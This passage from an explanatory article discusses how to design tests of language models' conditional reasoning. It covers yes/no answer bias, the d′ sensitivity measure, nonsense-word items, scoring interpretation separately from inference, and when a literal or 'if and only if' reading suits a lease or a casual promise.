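The full pattern of answers separates most of the rows. The larger Mistral model, for instance, comes closest to the reader who takes "if" literally but can't do MT. But two pairs of rows are still identical. The "if and only if" reader gives the same answers as a model that always says "Yes", and the reader who doubts neutral conditionals gives the same answers as one that always says "No".

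Two easy control questions would separate the two readers in the table that always give the same answer from the rest. One question gives a conclusion that repeats a premise, such as "Sue was not at the wedding; therefore Sue was not at the wedding." The other gives a conclusion that contradicts a premise. All the other readers should answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second.

### Designing a better test

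A better test would include all four arguments and the control questions, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. It would also vary the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes several sources of bias, including an option's position, its label, the answer word and the verdict it expresses. A model that often answers "No" may simply be biased toward the second option or the letter B.

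Reversing the question helps to show whether a model is judging the claim or just favouring a particular answer word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models leaned towards "no" both when asked whether they agreed that a sentence was a definition and when asked whether they disagreed. But testers have to word the reversed question carefully. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on how they expressed the negation. "Is it not correct that...?" can suggest that the answer should be "yes", while "Is it incorrect that...?" is less leading.

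We can also measure a preference for one answer separately from the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Kou and colleagues do this for some of their "some" sentences with a method from signal detection theory. Applied to arguments, H would be the share of valid arguments that a model accepts and F the share of invalid ones. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, which gives a measure of sensitivity:

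$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A model that accepts 90% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones has a d′ of about 1.28, as does a model that accepts 50% of valid arguments and 10% of invalid ones. By this measure, they are equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but on a test with only valid arguments, the first would score 90% and the second 50%. Using d′ corrects for a general preference for "Yes" or "No", but a model that reads "if" as "if and only if" would still look insensitive to validity if the test scored its answers by the literal meaning of "if".

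Some of the questions should use nonsense words, so that a reader can't answer from background knowledge or doubt a premise about real pets. Holliday and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how often models said "yes" to ordinary questions and to nonsense versions of the same arguments, which suggests the models were responding mostly to the arguments' form. But nonsense words remove the context that makes it natural to read "if" as "if and only if". They also remove any sense that p is relevant to q in "if p, then q", and that relevance affects how acceptable a conditional seems to people and to some of the models Orth and colleagues tested. It is therefore best to measure inference with nonsense questions and interpretation with ordinary ones.

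In the Inverse Scaling Prize's modus tollens task, a "No" to the question of whether the conclusion is correct could mean either that the conclusion is false or that the premises don't settle it. Asking directly about Mary, the person in the premises, and adding a "cannot tell" option would help to distinguish the two.

| What the reader thinks | "Mary wasn't there. Is the conclusion correct?" | "Was Mary there?" |
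| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary was not there | Yes | No |
| Nothing follows | No | Cannot tell |
| Mary was there | No | Yes |

Testers should report "cannot tell" separately instead of counting it as wrong. Ozeki and colleagues calculate a resolution rate, the share of disputed questions on which a model gives either the formal or the everyday answer. If models answer in their own words instead, their answers are hard to classify. Kou and colleagues tried using language models to do this, but the best agreed only moderately with human labels (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

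The prompt should also specify the task. An instruction to assume the premises and, in Ozeki and colleagues' words, "ignore conversational or pragmatic interpretations" would test whether a model can reason from the literal premises. Asking what people would naturally take the speaker to mean would test whether it can interpret a speaker. A version with no instruction would show what the model does by default.

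People should take the same test as models, with the same wording, and without looking anything up, which the Prize's crowd workers could do. Testers should also report participants' education, given the difference between arts and science students. Morosi and colleagues excluded participants who got fewer than six of nine filler questions right. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it may also raise the human average, so any such rule should apply to models as well.

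### Scoring interpretation and inference separately

Kou and colleagues point out that when a sentence allows two readings, accuracy alone can't distinguish a change of interpretation from a loss of competence. A test therefore needs two scores. The interpretation score is the share of conditionals that a model reads as instructed. The inference score is the share of its answers that are correct under the reading it used.

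To find out which reading a model used, we can ask a separate question, much as Politzer did with the students: "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was too. Could Sue have been there without Mary?" "Yes" indicates the literal reading and "No" the "if and only if" one. The question must be separate because, if we inferred the reading from the answer we are marking, every acceptance of AC would count as evidence of the reading that makes AC valid, and we could never mark it as an error.

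Suppose the instructions ask for the literal reading, but a model's answers to separate questions show that it reads every conditional as "if and only if".

| | MP | MT | AC | DA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the conclusion follows (%) | 98 | 62 | 95 | 60 | |
| Correct on the literal reading (%) | 98 | 62 | 5 | 40 | 51 |
| Correct on the model's own reading (%) | 98 | 62 | 95 | 60 | 79 |

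When its answers are marked literally, the model seems to be guessing. Scoring interpretation and inference separately gives it 0% for interpretation, because it never used the reading the instructions asked for, and 79% for inference. Nearly all its remaining errors are on MT and DA, the two arguments that require it to reason backwards. Clearer instructions might correct its reading, but they wouldn't teach it to do MT.

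### When each reading is wanted

Suppose a lease says, "If the tenant pays more than 30 days late, the landlord may end the lease." A tenant who always pays on time asks an AI assistant whether the landlord can end the lease. An assistant that reads "if" as "only if" would say no, but another clause may let the landlord end it for damage or subletting. The literal reading is safer because contracts often list several grounds in different places. Lawyers sometimes argue that naming one ground excludes others, but they have to defend that inference, and an assistant that relies on it should state it too.

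A casual promise calls for the opposite approach. If a parent offers a child five dollars to mow the lawn and the child doesn't do it, "I can't tell whether you'll get the money" is logically correct but unhelpful. A better answer is that the child probably won't get it, unless the parent had other chores in mind. In a similar example from Kou and colleagues, someone at work reports that "some of the tests failed". An assistant that reads this literally has to allow that all of them failed, but a coworker would normally assume that some passed.

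Neither case gives a model a reason to reject modus tollens. Suppose the lease also says that if the landlord has received the deposit, the tenant has a receipt, and we accept that this is always true. Then if the tenant has no receipt, the landlord hasn't received the deposit. Likewise, if we trust the parent's promise and the child never gets five dollars, the child didn't mow the lawn.
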